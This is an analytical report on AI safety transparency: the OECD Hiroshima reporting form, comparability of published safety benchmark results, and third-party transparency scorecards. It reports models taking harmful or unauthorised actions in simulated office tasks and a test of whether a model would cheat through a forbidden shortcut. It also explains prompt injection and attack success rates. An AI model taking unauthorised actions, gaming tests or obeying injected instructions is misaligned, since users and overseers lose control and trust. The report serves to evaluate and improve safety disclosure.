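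### What the OECD took from the Brookings recommendations

Brookings published Bogen and colleagues' recommendations in January 2026, four months before the launch. The OECD adopted their recommendations on question format more fully than those on evidence.

| Recommendation | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|
| Combine structured and open-ended questions | Adopted |
| Match questions to each role | Partly adopted, through the symbols |
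| Give short examples of good answers | Not adopted; the form has examples of practices but no model answers |
| Let readers filter reports by type of organisation, size and topic | Not adopted by late November 2026 |
| Disclose independent audits of the reported information | Not adopted |
| Add quantitative measurements | Fields for the names of metrics, but none for results |
| Separate current practices from plans | Only in places, such as the questions on agents and on telling users about AI |

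Filters would be the easiest to add. In November, readers could browse the OECD's list of reports by keyword, country or reporting period. The new form already collects each organisation's role and, optionally, its size. The OECD could use this information to let a hospital see only reports from application developers, or a researcher only those from model developers.

Model answers would take more work, because the OECD would have to decide what counts as a good answer. The guide from Japan's communications ministry partly makes up for the lack of model answers, but the ministry warns that some questions have changed since version 1.0.

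The missing question about audits matters more. Bogen and colleagues wanted companies to disclose whether anyone independent had reviewed parts of their report, who did so, when, and what they found. Version 2.0 mentions "independent auditors" only as one of the groups that an organisation might work with or give access to its reporting channels. Readers therefore cannot tell whether an auditor checked an answer against internal records or the company's communications department wrote it alone. The OECD could have added a few fields for this without having to check anything itself.

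Version 2.0 also encourages links more than Bogen and colleagues wanted. Several follow-up questions call for web addresses, including those on model documentation, privacy policies and training data. But a link attached to a specific claim is easier to use than a general reference to a company's website.

### Who has reported

When the new version was launched, more than 50 organisations had pledged to use it, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. Anthropic, Meta and xAI were not on the OECD's list of pledges.

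The pledges did not reliably predict who would report. By the end of November, only about 20 of the organisations on the list had a 2026 report on the OECD's website, including OpenAI and Microsoft but not Amazon or Mistral AI. Anthropic was not on the list but reported in the second quarter. Google very probably reported in the same quarter, since the OECD's list has an American entry in the same form as the one for Google's 2025 report.

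The OECD published 31 of the 2026 reports together on 2 October, and four more followed in November, bringing the total on the website to 35. Ten of the 35 came from France, which held the G7 presidency and had produced none in 2025. Japan had eight, the United States seven and Canada four. One of the Canadian reports is from OpenText, a task force member that had not reported in 2025.

Nine of the 25 organisations from the first round, including Amazon, SoftBank and Preferred Networks, had not reported again. Their last reports were more than 12 months old, so they could be removed from the page of participants under the OECD's rules, but those reports were still in the list of submissions.

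The framework has grown mostly among organizations other than frontier AI developers. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI supplied five of the 25 reports in the first round. By the end of November 2026, they had supplied four of that year's 35, assuming the American entry is Google's.

### The OECD's first analyses

Two articles by OECD staff contain the first findings. *Inside AI risk management*, published on 23 November 2026, introduces the 31 reports that organisations submitted between June and September. *Governing agentic AI*, published on 1 December, examines what the same organisations reported about AI agents.

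| Finding | Organisations |
|---|---|
| Build or deploy AI agents | 26 of 31 (84%) |
| Report specific practices for identifying risks from agents | 20 of those 26 (77%) |
| Describe how they include agents in risk management across a system's life | 16 of 26 (62%) |
| Describe assessing the whole system, not only the model | 8 of 26 (31%) |

A whole-system assessment covers the model together with its tools, data, memory and connections to other systems. The same mistake can have very different effects depending on what the model is able to do. If a model misreads an invoice, an employee may notice before anyone pays, but if the model can also make payments, the money may already be gone. Such an assessment evidently does not require a large safety team, since one company with fewer than ten employees told the OECD that it checks which tools and connectors each AI product can reach and what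 the product could do "without human action".

These findings include counts, unlike most of the OECD's findings from 2025. Most of the agent users report a specific way of identifying the risks, while fewer than a third describe an assessment of the whole system.

The meaning of the drop from 20 to 8 is less clear. Question 2 has a box for practices that identify risks from agents, with space for details, but the form has no box for assessing the whole system, so the OECD staff probably found the eight by reading free-text answers. Some of the other 18 may assess only the model, and others may assess the whole system but not have thought to mention it.

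The 26 organisations also use agents on very different scales. Some have a handful of internal research agents, while others have added agent features to thousands of product releases. A simple policy might suit the first group but be inadequate for the second, yet each organisation counts once in the percentages.

At the launch, the OECD asked for reports by 1 September 2026 for its next review. It now plans a fuller analysis of reports submitted by 15 January 2027.

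### Comparable facts or comparable ticks

Tick-boxes make answers more consistent, and some record facts that an outsider could check. For example, organisations state whether a national AI safety or security institute takes part in their testing, and a journalist could check this with the institute. They can also tick that they pay people who report vulnerabilities, and the follow-up question calls for a link or details.

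Most boxes are too broad to show whether an organisation does something for all its AI products or only one. In question 15.A, organisations tick the kinds of information they publish "for any of your AI products", so a company that publishes red-teaming results for one of its 40 products can tick the same box as a company that publishes them for all 40. The questions on secure testing and privacy also apply to "any" AI technology the organisation develops or deploys. The OECD could remove this ambiguity by having each organisation fill in the boxes for one named system, such as its most widely used product.

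The new footnote defining red-teaming also creates a problem, because the OECD took the definition from cybersecurity, where the term means imitating an attack on "an enterprise's security posture". This fits the simulated attacks on its own defences that TELUS Digital reported in 2025 better than it fits OpenAI's red-teaming, in which people try to get harmful answers from a model. Both companies could reasonably tick the box for red-teaming, and a reader who counted the ticks would treat two different activities as one. The form still does not define "advanced AI systems" or "incident", despite requests for clearer terms in the 2024 pilot.

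Ticking a box also takes little effort. If customers or officials began to count ticks, companies would have a reason to tick every box they could defend, and the count would become a less reliable measure of transparency (Goodhart's law).

The preset options are more useful for finding reports than for judging them. A developer that wants to learn how others monitor interactions between agents could find the organisations that ticked that box and read their explanations. Most of the facts that distinguish companies will be in those explanations, which companies can still write as vaguely as they did in 2025.

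### Risks without safeguards

A company can complete version 2.0 without saying which risks its own systems pose. In question 1, it can tick that it has an internal classification of risks without listing the risks, and in question 2, it can tick the methods it uses to find risks without saying what it found. Question 7 has a table for the tools and practices the company uses at each of six stages, from planning a system to monitoring it in use, but no column for the risk that each practice is meant to reduce. In question 1A, a company "may also" describe situations in which its systems could pose an intolerable risk, but it does not have to.

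Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unmitigated?* that companies should report which AI risks they face and which measures address them, so that outsiders can judge whether a company is managing its most important risks. They describe the Hiroshima framework as "voluntary, self-attested and unverified". They cite OECD publications from 2025 for the framework, but the new form still does not link risks to safeguards.

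The rows in question 7 are currently organized by stage, so a company can list a dozen good practices unrelated to its most serious risk. The OECD could link safeguards to risks by giving each risk its own row instead. A model developer might then enter "help with biological weapons" in one row, followed by the filter that blocks such answers and the date it last tested the filter. Readers would notice if another row named a risk but no safeguard.

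Saeri and colleagues base their argument on a study of the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value and a random sample of 100 from the next 900. They searched 539 annual reports and other public documents for any acknowledgement of 24 AI risks. A company counted as acknowledging a risk if it recognised that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it didn't describe a response.

Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged none of the 24 risks. The researchers estimate that 62% of the 1,000 largest also acknowledged none, plus or minus eight percentage points. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. Almost no company in the sample acknowledged dangerous capabilities, which AI experts in a companion survey had ranked among the most severe risks.

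These results do not show that companies are unaware of the risks. Saeri and colleagues note that a company may manage a risk without disclosing it, or disclose one without doing much about it. They collected most of the documents in January and February 2026, so the study cannot show what effect version 2.0 had. It also covers only listed companies, which excludes OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the developers for which the misalignment figure would matter most. Both discuss dangerous capabilities at length in their safety frameworks, so the results may not apply to them.

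The study suggests that companies left to choose their own topics tend to write about familiar risks. Saeri and colleagues therefore propose a standard set of risks for every company, plus others specific to its sector and role. They give the example of a hospital and a retailer using the same image-recognition model. The hospital may miss skin cancer in patients with darker skin, while fraudsters may trick the retailer's system for checking returned goods. Each controls how it uses the model but not how the developer trained it.

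Companies could object that listing risks and matching safeguards would help attackers or expose the companies to lawsuits. The risk of helping attackers justifies leaving out the details of a filter, but hardly the fact that a developer has one. The concern about lawsuits is harder to dismiss in a voluntary framework, because a company that fears being sued can stop reporting. Companies could also fill in a fixed list of risks with standard phrases copied from one another. Readers would still learn more from a standard phrase about biological weapons with no safeguard listed beside it than from a tick for having a risk classification.

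### Small firms and frontier developers

The OECD has good reasons to want small firms in the framework. Many harms depend on how a business uses a model, and a hospital's direct supplier may be a small company that builds on another company's model. Saeri and colleagues' example shows why that hospital would need more than a report from the model's developer. Wider participation also makes the absence of companies such as Meta and xAI more noticeable.

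But a form that a company with eight employees can finish in an afternoon is unlikely to be demanding for OpenAI. Bogen and colleagues had suggested a separate, lighter version for organisations with limited capacity so that the OECD would not have to lower its expectations for the main framework, but the OECD simplified the main form instead.

The two aims need not conflict, because the form already identifies each respondent's role. At present, the only question the OECD recommends solely for model developers is about training data. The OECD could add questions for developers of the most capable models about which dangerous capabilities they tested for, what they found and who checked the results. Small firms would not have to answer them. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already publish some of this information elsewhere, so the extra burden would be modest.

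The mix of respondents also limits what the OECD's percentages can show. The 31 reports in its first analyses come from organisations as different as OpenAI, Anthropic, Fayston Preparatory School and RATP, which runs public transport in Paris. The finding that 20 of 26 organisations have specific ways to identify risks from agents gives each organisation equal weight.

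## Comparing published safety test results

The Hiroshima questionnaire does not collect scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring method), so readers must look for them in model reports. Two developers can truthfully report very different percentages for models that behave alike, so percentages are not necessarily easier to compare than written descriptions of red-teaming.

### What has to match

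Seven conditions affect a test result: the test items, the model version, whether safeguards were on, the tools and time allowed, the number of attempts, the scoring rule, and the human baseline (how well people did on the same test). Readers can compare two results directly only if all seven match.

Even the format of the questions can affect how models compare. When OpenAI released its o3 model in April 2025, it reported results on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problems in laboratory work. Models had to pick one correct answer from a list, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind the test, later used a harder format in which both models had to identify every correct answer. o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) suggests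 that the easier format may have been unable to show o3's improvement over o1.

A model's name doesn't always identify which configuration the testers used. In October 2026 OpenAI gave SecureBio early access to GPT-6.2 Astra in several configurations. An early configuration with the external filters off rarely refused one set of dangerous biology requests, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). OpenAI then supplied an updated configuration that refused them all. Every configuration with the full production safeguards had refused them from the start.

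A score sometimes describes a mixture of two models. According to deeplearning.ai's *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, filters in Anthropic's own apps passed some questions for Claude Fable 5 to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, so a benchmark run there could measure both models.

Switching off safeguards is reasonable if the aim is to learn what a model can do. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) did so when it had GPT-6.2 Astra attack a simulated company network, and that the model succeeded in all 12 runs. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results do not describe the model in public use. They are relevant to what a thief could do with stolen weights, but much less relevant to what an ordinary customer could do.

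Safeguards can also change the gap between two models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in simulated office work, the older GPT-5.6 Sol caused a harmful or unauthorised outcome in 18.8% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 3.4%. When OpenAI added its usual instructions about asking for the user's approval, the rates fell to 8.0% and 3.0%, narrowing the gap from about 15 percentage points to five.

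Testers can raise a model's score by writing better prompts, giving it useful software or allowing it more computing time. A low score may therefore mean that the model lacks an ability or that the testers didn't try hard enough to bring it out.

Attack success rates depend on how a test defines success. The security firm Gray Swan ran a competition in prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page. According to Gray Swan's *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised*, an attack counted as a success only if the agent both did something harmful and concealed it from the user. A company that counted every harmful action could report a higher success rate from the same attempts.

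Human scores help readers interpret a model's results. In its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google compared the model's scores on chemistry and biology tests only with those of earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added experts' scores and found that the model beat the experts on three tests and may have matched them on three more. This comparison is imperfect because the experts took the harder version of the virology test.

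### One attempt or ten

The number of attempts can make a larger difference than any real difference between two models. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 20% of single attempts. It fails each attempt with probability 0.8, so if the attempts are independent, it fails all ten with probability 0.8^10, or about 0.11. The probability of at least one success is

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89

Two companies could accurately report 20% and 89% for the same ability if one measured success on a single attempt and the other measured success within several attempts. The single-attempt figure is more relevant to a user who asks once, and the other is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying.

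Readers cannot reliably convert between single-attempt and ten-attempt success rates, because attempts are rarely independent. A model that succeeds 40% of the time on half of the tasks and never on the other half averages 20% on single attempts. Over ten attempts, it succeeds at least once on only about 50% of the tasks, because more attempts don't help with those it can never do.

Real results show the same effect. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks. The second row of the table shows what the formula predicts from the single-attempt rate.

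| | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported success rate of attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63% |
| Rate if attempts were independent | 4.7% | 38% | 99% |

The model probably resisted some kinds of attack almost every time and others much less reliably. A company that published only the results for the attacks its model almost always resisted would leave out the information most useful to a customer whose agent reads thousands of emails a day.

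### Two developers on prompt injection

Anthropic and OpenAI published major model reports two days apart in September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model to date on an outside prompt-injection benchmark. OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra its most robust model to date against prompt injection. Each company compares its new model with its own earlier ones, so these claims don't show customers which company's model is more robust.

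The figures are also hard to compare. The table lists OpenAI's result on Gray Swan's benchmark next to figures from Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.8, as quoted by the technology news site VentureBeat.

| | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 1,810 selected from Gray Swan's 2026 competitions | Produced by a Gray Swan tool that adapts its attacks |
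| Setting | Coding, computer use and other tools combined | Coding, with browsing reported separately |
| Safeguards | On | Off and on |
| Attempts | 15 | 1 |
| Success rate of attacks | 8.5% | 7.03% without safeguards, 2.09% with them |

These results can't reliably show whether Claude with its safeguards on is more resistant than GPT-6 Astra. Comparing the published rates directly makes Claude look about four times as resistant. But if 15 independent attempts against Claude each had a 2.09% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 27% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra would look better. The Claude Opus 4.5 results show that the assumption of independence can be far off, and an attacker that adapts is probably tougher than a fixed list of attacks.

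Each company provides some of what a reader needs. OpenAI gives the number and origin of the attacks, and its chart also gives results for one and ten attempts. It doesn't give a margin of error for the 8.5%, state how much reasoning the model was allowed, or say whether an attack had to be concealed to count. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra had its safeguards on, but in the accompanying text it doesn't say the same of GPT-5.6 Sol, for which it reports 27.0%.

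Anthropic separates the results by what the agent was doing, which matters to a customer who needs only a coding assistant. In its September report, it also states which configuration it used for each group of tests. But it takes most figures for other developers' models from those developers' publications or public leaderboards, so a table comparing rival models may combine results from tests run under different conditions.

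OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much a model's measured weakness to prompt injection depends on the test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded about 0.05% of the time, while attacks hidden in outside content succeeded 3.77% of the time. OpenAI also published the 27.0% figure from Gray Swan's benchmark, which is more than 500 times the lowest of the three.

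The same figure can also describe very different results. In Gray Swan's competition, 8.5% of attacks on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded, the worst result among 13 models. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also 8.5%, but it counts an attack as successful if at least one of 15 attempts worked, so it is a much better result.

OpenAI's report on GPT-5.2 did not show how success rates changed with repeated attempts, as VentureBeat noted. OpenAI now shows this for the Gray Swan benchmark. But it warns that scores in older reports are generally not comparable with the new ones, because it has changed its test data and scoring methods. It has also retired two of its prompt-injection tests because recent models do so well on them.

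### How few safety benchmarks developers share

Developers already publish comparable results when they want to show what their models can do. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, shows which of nine capability benchmarks and nine safety and responsible AI benchmarks developers reported for each of seven models. Of 63 possible results in each category, developers reported 36 for capability and five for safety and responsible AI. Three of those five were for Claude Opus 4.5.

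Stanford HAI cautions that the empty cells do not mean developers ignore safety. Developers run internal tests but rarely disclose results on shared benchmarks. Some qualities are also hard to capture in a single score. Fairness, for example, may need different measures in hiring and in medicine. This difficulty explains the gaps for fairness better than the gaps for resistance to attack, which testers can measure in much the same way for any chatbot.

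The choice of benchmarks accounts for some of the gap. One of the nine benchmarks is from 2021, and a developer may reasonably drop an old test that no longer separates good models from bad ones. The models in the tables are also about a year old, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both since reported results on outside prompt-injection benchmarks.

However, results from tests with the same name are not always comparable. Anthropic and OpenAI both used ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, in their September 2026 reports. Anthropic lists it among its capability measures. OpenAI took some of the hardest problems and added a forbidden shortcut to see whether the model would cheat. GPT-6 Astra never tried the shortcut and solved the assigned problem 1.3% of the time. A reader who compared that 1.3% with a score on the ordinary benchmark would badly underestimate the model's hacking ability.

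### The STREAM standard

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for what developers should disclose about safety tests. They consulted 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. The first version covers only benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities, and has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | Criteria | What the developer should report |
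|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | 3 | The danger in question, which results would confirm it or rule it out, and a sample question and answer |
| Test construction and scoring | 9 | The number and type of questions, who or what graded the answers, and how the developer checked the grading |
| Conditions for the model | 3 | The exact version, the safeguards in place, and how testers tried to bring out its full ability |
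| Model performance | 3 | Typical or best scores, the margin of error, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | How people performed and who they were, or why there is no human baseline and what replaces it |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have changed it, expected near-term progress, the time allowed for interpreting results before release, and any disagreements |

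Reed and two colleagues, all of whom also worked on the standard, applied it to the 2025 reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two analysts worked separately, and all three authors then settled any differences. They also let the companies comment. They counted 23 criteria in all, because some are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading.

Eight of the 23 criteria were fully met by at least one report for at least one test, and another eight were partly met. No report met the remaining seven. Reports met fewer criteria on individual tests. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria on its better-documented test and 8 of 22 on another. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19.

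All three companies used a form of the virology test, but only Google gave margins of error, and only Anthropic and OpenAI gave human scores. Each could therefore improve its report by adding something a rival already publishes. None provided a sample question, a full account of how testers brought out the model's abilities, or a clear statement of what evidence would have led to a different conclusion.

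Three reports from spring 2025 cannot show how developers report now, and the companies that wrote them were already among the most open. But the results show that much of the standard was achievable, since these companies had between them already met two-thirds of it at least in part.

STREAM assesses how well a developer describes a test, so a poor test with a full description can do well. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* (Tiedrich, 2026, on the OECD's website) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's warning that tests often fail to predict how AI performs in practice. A full description does not make a test more predictive, but it lets readers see how far the test was from real use.

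Several other proposals address reporting beyond chemistry and biology. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) found that developers used 52 different headings for evaluation information. They recommend 20 to 30 standard fields in a format that software can read. This would make results easier to find, but the fields would also need to cover test conditions such as the number of attempts.

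Two proposals focus on research papers. *Frontier Lag* (2026) introduces VERSIO-AI, a set of seven reporting fields for studies that test existing models. It proposes adding the fields to guidelines that medical researchers already use, and creating a separate document only for studies that no guideline covers. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) calls on a leading machine-learning conference to set such standards. A conference can reject a paper that leaves out the model version, but it has no power over a report that a company publishes on its own website.

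### What developers may need to keep back

Developers have good reasons not to publish everything. A detailed account of a biological test could help someone misuse a model. Published questions can also end up in the training data of later models, which may then reproduce memorized answers. Anthropic disclosed in its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 that it had trained the model on public test questions from ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning benchmark. It replaced a chart of scores on the public test with a chart of scores on questions not used in training.

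Outside testers also worry that their questions will leak. Some withheld their private questions from Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic required users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days. Withholding questions protects a test but leaves gaps in comparisons between models.

Commercial secrecy is a third reason. The prompts and software that get the best performance from a model may be valuable to competitors, and Mamirov and colleagues note that full documentation can also reveal training methods and data sources. Writing the documentation also takes staff time, often just before a release. McCaslin and colleagues offer a three-page template to reduce the work.

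Developers sometimes leave out more than these reasons justify. An attacker gains little from knowing that a test had 200 questions, that the model had ten attempts or that its safeguards were off. Knowing the margin of error would hardly help a rival build a better model. Even a sample question need not be dangerous, since the developer can black out the sensitive words, and publishing one question exposes far less of the test than publishing them all.

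McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers share sensitive details with an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from that body in the model report. When Reed and colleagues applied the standard, they gave credit for a withheld detail if the developer explained that it was sensitive and provided such a statement.

More simply, developers can state what they have left out and why, without any outside help. Reed and colleagues could only guess whether the missing sample questions in the 2025 reports were an oversight or a security measure. A line such as "We withheld the prompts because they could help attackers" would have answered the question. But companies could use the same line to hide a weak test, so a statement from an outsider who has seen the prompts is more credible.

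The evidence that would change a company's conclusion is harder to specify in advance. Developers often weigh many results together, and a fixed pass mark might force a decision their experts no longer agree with. Reed and colleagues therefore suggest that companies publish provisional thresholds, which they can revise. OpenAI already sets indicative thresholds internally, and Anthropic publishes thresholds for individual benchmarks. If both companies also explained how a set of results would combine into a higher risk rating, readers could see when the same evidence would lead one company to act but not the other.

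## How outsiders score company disclosures

Few readers have time to read dozens of company documents, so researchers and campaigners read them and publish scores. They choose what to look for, collect evidence, grade it, usually let the companies respond, and add up the results. Their decisions at each step can change which company ranks first.

### From documents to a number

Scorers start with a list of indicators, such as whether a company discloses the size of its training data. The list largely determines what the final score measures. For example, a score based on ten indicators about training data and one about security mostly measures openness about data.

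Scorers can use public documents alone, as Wang and colleagues did when they scored the White House commitments, but this misses work that a company never described. They can also send companies a questionnaire, which can reveal unpublished facts, but only from companies that answer.

Outsiders can grade a disclosure yes or no, which is the easiest method to repeat, or on a scale, which gives credit for partial answers but requires more judgement. Mamirov and colleagues had three language models do the grading. Each model labelled a topic as detailed, merely mentioned or absent in a company's documentation, and the majority decided. Grading the documentation for 50 models this way cost less than $3 in total.

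When companies see their draft scores, they can correct mistakes and point to documents the scorers missed. This makes the scores more accurate, but it also favours companies with staff who have time to contest their scores.

### The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index

A foundation model is a general-purpose model on which other products can be built. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition of an annual index, scored 13 companies on what they disclose about their main model. It was published in December 2025, and a year later the project's home page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), still listed it as the newest edition.

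The index has 100 indicators, each worth one point.

| Part | Indicators | What they cover | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 34 | Training data, computing power, energy, cost | 9.2 |
| Model | 30 | Properties, capabilities, risks, safeguards, release | 13.8 |
| Downstream | 36 | Use, effects, monitoring, usage rules, accountability | 17.8 |

Each item disclosed earns one point, so topics split into more items carry more weight. A company can earn three points by disclosing the energy use, carbon emissions and water use of training, but only one by disclosing the level at which it considers a risk unacceptable.

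The researchers contacted 23 companies. AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer wrote their own reports on all 100 indicators. The researchers prepared reports from public sources for Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI, with help from an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude. The other ten companies, which included Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, do not appear in the index. The scores are for the companies' main models as of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 3, so they are of little use for judging the models on sale now.

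Two team members independently scored each of the 1,300 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 89.4% and settled the other 138 by discussion. The companies then had a chance to respond, and the average score rose by almost ten points, from about 31. If each scorer had awarded a point 31% of the time, Cohen's kappa for their initial scores, which corrects for chance agreement, would be about 0.75.

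A company can earn a point without disclosing the fact in question. For example, a company that rents its computers can earn the point for energy use by stating that it does not have the figure and naming the provider that does. If a contract forbids disclosure, a company can generally earn the point by explaining the restriction.

The final average was 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest score in any edition, and Midjourney and xAI each scored 14. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs averaged 78, well above a middle group that included Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta.

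Companies disclosed least about the properties of their training data, such as its size and languages, earning 15% of the points on average. They earned 25% for data on how people use their models, 26% for computing power and 29% for the models' effects. Ten of the 13 companies gave none of the key facts about the environmental impact of training. Twelve disclosed tests of their models' capabilities, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at release. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers cannot tell how much of a good result comes from memorization.

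The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell 17 points in 2025. That fall overstates how much companies' behaviour changed, because the researchers also changed the indicators. Of the 100 used in 2025, 55 were new and only nine were unchanged, and several had been made stricter. The researchers also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time. Those four averaged about 22, and without them the 2025 average would have been 49.

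Some of the retreat was real, however. Of the nine companies scored in both years, seven did worse in 2025. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its source of computing power, and Meta stated how many chips it used for training. In 2025 neither disclosed the same information for its new model. But IBM rose from 64 to 95, so the commercial pressures on AI companies do not make openness impossible.

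### Why self-written reports scored twice as high

The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, while the six whose reports the researchers prepared averaged 25. The six may have scored lower because they are more secretive, or because the companies and the researchers put unequal effort into preparing the reports. More open companies may also have been more willing to write their own reports, a selection effect.

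Wan and colleagues mainly credit the effort of writing a report, because a company can search its own records and publish facts that no outsider could have found. In the 2024 edition, the first for which companies wrote their own reports, each company disclosed new information for 16.6 indicators on average. Those points represent a real gain in transparency, since outsiders learned more.

Outsiders can also miss facts that are already public. In 2025 the AI agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed on 8 to 17 indicators per company, and the researchers found information that the agent had missed on 4 to 16. The researchers combined the results of both searches but probably still missed some documents.

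As further evidence, the researchers note that on 59% of the upstream indicators, only self-written reports scored. This evidence is weaker than it seems because IBM earned all 34 upstream points, so the figure means only that none of the six researcher-prepared reports scored on about 20 of these indicators. Other companies that wrote their own reports may have scored nothing on them either. OpenAI, for example, earned at most three of the 34 points.

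Secrecy better explains OpenAI's low upstream score, since the company had the form, the relevant information and at least four weeks to answer. Other companies were open about withholding information. Amazon stated that it does not publicly disclose the requested information for 33 indicators, and Google said the same for 30. Anthropic, which commented on the report prepared for it, called the information proprietary for 27. Google argued that exact figures for computing power, combined with other details, could help competitors work out its methods.

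To check whether companies that were already more open were more likely to write reports, the researchers compared the two groups on six indicators that depend on something inherently public, such as downloadable weights or a change log. A company could not earn these points by filling in a form. The companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 of the six points and the others averaged 3.5, which suggests that the volunteers were more open to begin with. But every company earned the points for a change log and terms of use, so the whole difference comes from four indicators and 13 companies.

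IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs also account for much of the gap. Without them, the average for companies that wrote their own reports falls from 54 to 36.5, less than 12 points above the average for those that did not. Anthropic did not write its own report but scored 46, more than Amazon, Google, Meta or OpenAI. Effort could explain most of the remaining gap, because companies gained almost ten points on average after seeing their draft scores. Of the six companies that did not write reports, the researchers name only Anthropic and DeepSeek as taking part in that stage.

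All three explanations therefore have some support, but the data cannot show how much each contributes. For example, Google, unlike Mistral, wrote its own report, so the gap between Google's score of 41 and Mistral's 18 is not a fair measure of how much more secretive Mistral is.

### Grading the promises in safety frameworks

A December 2025 study graded the quality of the promises in 12 safety frameworks that companies had published after signing the Seoul commitments. It used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave equal weight to four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process.

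For each criterion, a framework could receive 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. Firm wording such as "we will" scored higher than loose wording such as "we may consider". One researcher gave the first grade on each criterion, and two others reviewed all the grades. The review helps keep the grading consistent, but it is a weaker check than independent scoring because the reviewers can see the first grade.

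Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33% and G42 at 24%. The organisation behind the study discloses that it helped G42 write its framework. The median score was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%.

These percentages are low partly because the researchers scored companies against an ideal they did not expect a young industry to meet. They also calculated that a company adopting the best existing provision for every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Most companies could therefore improve a great deal by copying their rivals.

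The study scored the frameworks as written. A company could earn credit for a threshold that was too high to catch a dangerous model, while a company with strong internal practices but a short document would score poorly. Companies may also break their promises. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model report, although it had committed in its framework to share test results.

### The AI Safety Index

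The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader in scope. Its July edition rates nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence collected up to 3 June. The evidence includes model reports, research papers, benchmark results and answers to a company survey.

Seven outside reviewers read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in each area. They included the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Sneha Revanur, whose organisation Encode campaigns for AI regulation. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each piece of evidence. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential, so readers cannot see how much the reviewers disagreed.

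Anthropic received a C+ overall, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. The reviewers criticised all three, along with Meta, for weakening or dropping promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Axios focused on these changes in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

An overall grade can combine very different results. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic received a B+ for sharing information but only a D+ for existential safety, which covers how well a company has prepared for AI that could threaten humanity's survival.

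### Disclosure, policy and safety

The three scorers rank the same companies differently.

| Company | Transparency index, 2025 (out of 100) | Framework study, 2025 | AI Safety Index, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Not graded | Not graded |
| Anthropic | 46 | 34% | C+ |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 41 | 20% | C |
| OpenAI | 35 | 33% | C |
| Meta | 31 | 21% | D+ |
| Mistral | 18 | No framework to grade | F |
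| xAI | 14 | 16% | F |

Google disclosed more than OpenAI about its model, but the graders thought OpenAI's safety framework was much better. Both results can be correct, because the first column measures disclosure and the second measures the quality of a written policy. The AI Safety Index combines both measures with some evidence of how models behave. The columns also cover different periods. The framework study, for example, assessed Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

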